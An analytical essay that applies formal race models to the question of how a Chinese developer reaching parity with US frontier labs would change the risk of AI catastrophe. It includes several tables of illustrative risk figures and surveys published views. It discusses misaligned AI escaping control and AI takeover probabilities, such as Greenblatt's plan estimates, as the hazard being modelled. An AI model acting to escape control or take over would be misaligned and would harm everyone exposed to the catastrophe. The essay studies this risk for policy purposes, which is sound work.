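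A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. µ reflects how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. A weak team can win by dropping its precautions if µ is small, but gains little from doing so if µ is large.

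The simplest case is one in which every team knows all the others' capabilities. If the second-best team is Δ behind the best, it can draw level only by lowering its safety to s − Δ, where s is the leader's safety level. Winning that way is worth s − Δ to it, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e), where e is the enmity between teams. Overtaking is worthwhile if s is greater than Δ/e, so a leader that wants to stay ahead can have a safety level of at most Δ/e. With e = 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader's safety level is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. Halving the enmity doubles the safety level to 0.6 and cuts the chance of disaster to 40%. If there is no lead, the winner takes no precautions.

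This is a formal version of the argument that a lead gives the leader time to work on safety. Here too, a Chinese developer does not reduce the lead, Δ, if it only catches up with a US company that is already right behind the leader.

Armstrong and colleagues also consider teams that know only their own capability and teams that don't know any team's capability, including their own. The table gives the chance of disaster from their formulas when µ is 2.

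| What each team knows | 3 teams, e = 1 | 4 teams, e = 1 | 4 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 33% | 50% | 0% |
| Only its own | 50% | 60% | 36% |
| Everyone's | 53% | 61% | 39% |

A fourth team adds 8 to 17 percentage points to the risk when enmity is at its highest. Halving the enmity among four teams reduces the risk by more than removing one of them would. The risk is lowest when teams lack information, because a team that does not know it is behind has less reason to gamble. Real developers know a good deal about each other's public models but much less about unreleased ones, so they fall between the last two rows.

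Adding teams to a race can lower the risk of disaster. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take the risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more competitors. If µ is 5 and e is 0.5, a fourth team lowers the chance of disaster from 1.6% to about 1.3%.

It therefore matters a great deal how much safety work slows developers down. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that the effect of safety work on the race is "too small to matter." In the model, that corresponds to a large µ, meaning that developers have little to gain from cutting corners. OpenAI, however, estimates the added cost of its new monitoring at 20%, which suggests that some precautions are not that cheap.

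*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested how people behave in such a race. Participants repeatedly chose between safe development and faster, unsafe development, which exposed them to a risk that accumulated over time. As the title indicates, falling behind led them to choose unsafe development. If companies behave the same way, a Chinese developer might become more careful as it catches up, while a US developer that lost its lead might become less careful. But the participants risked only their own results, while an AI developer also puts everyone else at risk.

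### How an extra developer speeds up the race

Teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose how safe to be, whereas companies in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) choose how fast to go. Each company decides what share of its compute to use for making its AI more capable. It uses a fixed 5% for safety research and the rest to serve customers.

The model covers the period between an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. The danger in any month rises with the AI's capability and the speed of progress, and falls as safety knowledge builds up. A catastrophe at one company destroys the value of every company. Otherwise, one company wins a commercial prize, and arriving a year before a rival multiplies a company's odds against that rival by 2.5.

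A company slows down only if another month of delay reduces the hazard, a running total of the danger, by at least

N·r + κ(N − 1)π

where N is the number of companies, r is the monthly discount rate, κ is how much an early arrival helps in winning the prize, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. With three companies, r = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the threshold is about 8.3% a month. If one rule set the same pace for everyone, the companies together would accept the delay for a reduction of just 0.25%.

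A company demands so much more when it decides alone because it counts only a third of the hazard its own speed adds, and because going faster can win it the prize at its rivals' expense. A fourth company strengthens both motives:

| Companies | Compute spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| 3, racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
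| 4, racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| 3, under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from an example by the AI Futures Project and set κ so that the model would reproduce them with three racing companies, so these figures are not forecasts. If the starting risk were 25% instead, a common rule would reduce it to about 4%.

The table also assumes that the number of companies doesn't change the industry's total hazard at a given speed, so the rise from 75% to 81% comes entirely from faster racing. Gan also tried giving each company its own fixed hazard, so that every new company adds to the total. In that version, companies may slow down as more join, but total risk still rose with each company added, from one to five.

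The companies in Gan's model are all in one country, so treating the fourth as Chinese applies the model to a case it doesn't cover. A Chinese developer would probably have less compute than the other three and answer to a different government. The result still gives reason to expect its arrival to change how its rivals behave.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) reach a similar conclusion in a different way in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. They find that when more companies divide a fixed pool of resources, a larger share of it goes to speed rather than safety. Above a certain number of companies, each keeps racing even though it expects success to do it more harm than good, because dropping out would forfeit its chance of winning and still leave it exposed to a catastrophe caused by a rival.

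In their model, extra resources always bring powerful AI sooner, but whether they make it more or less dangerous depends on the number of companies. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* explains that when there are few competitors, a company with more resources may spend more on safety as well as on speed. By limiting resources, chip controls could therefore make parity less likely but also leave a Chinese developer less careful if it reached parity anyway.

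#### Slowing down alone and sharing everything

One company can reduce the risk only a little by slowing down alone. In Gan's model, if one of three companies cuts its research to the level of the common rule, the other two cut theirs from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is about a quarter of the reduction the common rule achieves. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a credible promise to be careful leads rivals to slow down.

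On September 29, 2026, six US companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to internal controls and outside audits. It has no Chinese signatories. Gan expects the accord to lower risk somewhat, but not to slow the race, because it sets no limit on speed.

Gan's result on open source at first seems to support the Chinese approach. If every company published its discoveries immediately, none could get ahead, and each would bear the full hazard of its own research because that research would advance everyone's AI. They would all slow to the pace of the common rule.

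However, the release of Chinese models' weights falls far short of this ideal. It comes after a delay, reveals only part of how a developer built its model, and does not oblige US developers to publish anything. The race for the prize would continue. Gan's hazard covers only AI that escapes control, so an assessment of global risk would also have to weigh the benefit against the danger that someone will misuse the published weights.

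### Splitting the added risk

A simple formula can include a developer that is less careful than the others. Let h be the chance that a particular developer causes a global catastrophe over some period. If their failures are independent, the total risk is

1 − ∏(1 − h)

The symbol ∏ means that the terms for all the developers are multiplied together. Each term is the chance that one developer does not cause a catastrophe.

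All the numbers in this example are invented. Three US developers each have a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a Chinese developer that reaches parity has a 6% chance.

| Developers at the frontier | Calculation | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| Three US | 1 − 0.98³ | 5.9% |
| Three US and an equally careful Chinese one | 1 − 0.98⁴ | 7.8% |
| Three US and a less careful Chinese one | 1 − 0.98³ × 0.94 | 11.5% |

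Parity raises total risk by 5.6 percentage points. Of these, 1.9 come from having an extra developer at the frontier and 3.8 from that developer's weaker safety practice (the parts do not add up exactly because of rounding). If the chance of parity is 30%, the expected increase is 1.7 points, of which 1.1 come from weaker safety practice.

The part due to weaker practice can be written as

p × S × (h_C − h_U)

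Here p is the chance of parity, S is the chance that no US developer causes a catastrophe (0.94 in the example), h_C is the risk from the Chinese developer, and h_U is the risk from a single US developer. Evidence about lags and chips helps estimate p, while evidence about testing and safeguards helps estimate the difference between h_C and h_U.

The Chinese developer already posed some of this 6% risk when it was behind, because attackers can misuse a model that trails the frontier. If that earlier risk was 1%, parity would raise the total by 4.7 points instead of 5.6. But several Chinese developers might reach the frontier at about the same time, since they learn from each other's published work. Two of them at 6% each would bring the total to 16.8%.

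#### How large the difference in practice could be

Nobody has measured h for any developer, and grades for safety practice cannot be converted into probabilities. But a modest difference in effort could plausibly make a large difference to the risk. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), another race model, gives the chance that a powerful AI is misaligned as

h = e^(−λτ)

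where τ is the time available for safety work and λ is how fast the developer learns, which rises with its investment in safety. A 2% risk requires λτ to be 3.9, and a 6% risk requires 2.8. A developer that learned 28% more slowly, or stopped 28% sooner, would therefore be three times as dangerous. This depends on the assumption that each unit of safety work removes the same fraction of the remaining risk.

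*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) gives a much wider range. It estimates a 7% risk of AI takeover with strong international cooperation and about ten years for safety work, and a 75% risk with almost no dedicated safety effort. These scenarios differ in available time as well as care, so only part of the gap could apply to two developers working at the same date.

### How other assumptions change the answer

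The table shows total risk with and without a Chinese developer at parity, under different assumptions. The last two columns are in percentage points.

| Assumption | Without | With | Increase | From weaker practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 5.9% | 11.5% | 5.6 | 3.8 |
| Half of each US developer's risk has a shared cause | 4.0% | 8.8% | 4.9 | 3.9 |
| Chinese developer is as safe as US ones (2%) | 5.9% | 7.8% | 1.9 | 0 |
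| US developers are as dangerous as the Chinese one (6%) | 16.9% | 21.9% | 5.0 | 0 |
| Chinese developer displaces a US one | 5.9% | 9.7% | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| Only the winner can cause a catastrophe | 2.0% | 3.0% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Chinese developer's risk falls to 3% before parity | 5.9% | 8.7% | 2.8 | 0.9 |

Developers use similar methods, so the same undetected flaw could affect all of them. According to Import AI, Shanghai AI Laboratory's 2025 tests of Chinese and Western models gave results similar to those Western developers had reported, which makes shared flaws more likely. In the table, a shared flaw has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe and affects every developer. An extra developer then adds only about one percentage point of risk, because some of its failures would have happened elsewhere anyway. The risk added by weaker practice hardly changes, because the shared flaw doesn't contribute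 to the difference between developers.

US developers publish more and test more than Chinese developers, but this may not make a catastrophe less likely. If Chinese developers are as safe as US developers appear to be, parity adds only 1.9 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe. If US developers are as dangerous as Chinese developers appear to be, parity adds 5.0 points to a risk that is already 16.9% without it. Weaker Chinese practice adds nothing in either case, but the overall risk is much higher in the second.

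A Chinese developer might displace a US company from the frontier by taking its customers and investment. The number of frontier developers would then stay at three, so the whole increase in risk would come from weaker safety practice.

Displacement is more extreme if the first very powerful AI can stop all later ones. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* assumes this, as do Armstrong and colleagues, whereas Gan assumes that any company can cause the catastrophe. If only the winner matters, the total risk is the average of the developers' risks, weighted by their chances of winning. With four contenders equally likely to win, that is 3%, compared with 2% for the three US ones alone. Adding a developer does not in itself raise the risk, although it may make everyone race harder.

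**Improvement before parity.** If there is an even chance that the Chinese developer's safety practice will match US practice by the time it reaches parity, its average risk is 4%. With a 30% chance of parity, weaker practice adds 0.6 percentage points, about half as much as before. A delay in reaching parity could also reduce the added risk if developers or regulators used the time to improve safety practice.

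Some of the improvement might be lost if developers respond by moving faster. In Gan's model, when safety research became more productive, racing companies sped up, which undid 26% to 34% of the reduction in risk. If a Chinese developer's risk would otherwise have fallen from 6% to 2%, losing 30% of that improvement would leave it at 3.2%.

#### The effect on US developers

The calculations so far keep the US developers' risk the same when a Chinese rival arrives. The race models suggest that it would rise. If each US developer's risk went from 2% to 2.5% because it cut its testing short, the total risk, including the Chinese developer's, would be 12.9% instead of 11.5%. The increase of about 1.3 points would come from American AI models, and it would be similar even if the Chinese developer were extremely careful.

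### Where published judgements disagree

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that the difference in safety practice matters greatly and, in effect, that h_C is well above h_U. Anthropic says that growing concern among Chinese researchers has not produced safety practices equal to those in the United States. It cites an assessment in which Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 refused far fewer requests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons than US models did. Anthropic adds that a close race would push companies in both countries to release models without proper checks, which would raise h_U as well.

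Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers, proposes reducing p. It believes that tighter controls on chips and distillation could secure a US lead of 12 to 24 months, and that a large lead would give the United States more influence over AI safety in China. Much of its concern is about repression and military power under an authoritarian government, which the formula leaves out because it counts only catastrophes. ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* accuses the company of treating its beliefs about this competition as articles of faith.

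*Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* offers a more hopeful view of h_C. It argues that the Chinese government would serve its own interests by requiring developers to write and follow Western-style safety policies. This would cost little, protect Chinese people from a catastrophe, and make Beijing's calls for international cooperation more credible. On this view, present practice is a problem that Beijing could reduce before parity.

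The Future of Life Institute puts less weight on the difference between countries. It calls inadequate safety "a global problem, not a regional one" and failed one company each from the United States, China and Europe. The French company Mistral scored lowest. Although the institute graded the three leading US developers well above the Chinese ones, its main complaint is that h_U is too high.

Perhaps nobody knows how to make very powerful AI safe, which is an even stronger reason to think the difference in safety practice matters little. *If the US slows down AI research won’t China just get there*, an answer to a common question, argues that in this case it does not matter which country is first. This view makes S small in the formula. If such an AI had a 90% chance of causing a catastrophe whoever built it, S would fall from 0.94 to about 0.09, and weaker Chinese practice would add about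 0.4 points at parity, compared with 3.8 in the original example. The difference matters most to people who think careful developers are fairly safe.

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* focuses on the risk from US companies. In its worked example, development at full speed has a 75% chance of ending in an AI takeover. US regulation based on the risk at each company could reduce this to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China.

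The group estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if US development stopped. That is longer than the estimated US lead of four to eight months because Chinese developers would have less to distill and fewer US discoveries to use. If the estimate is right, a US slowdown would lower h_U for up to a year without China reaching parity. If Chinese developers depend less on American work than the group thinks, the slowdown would raise p sooner.
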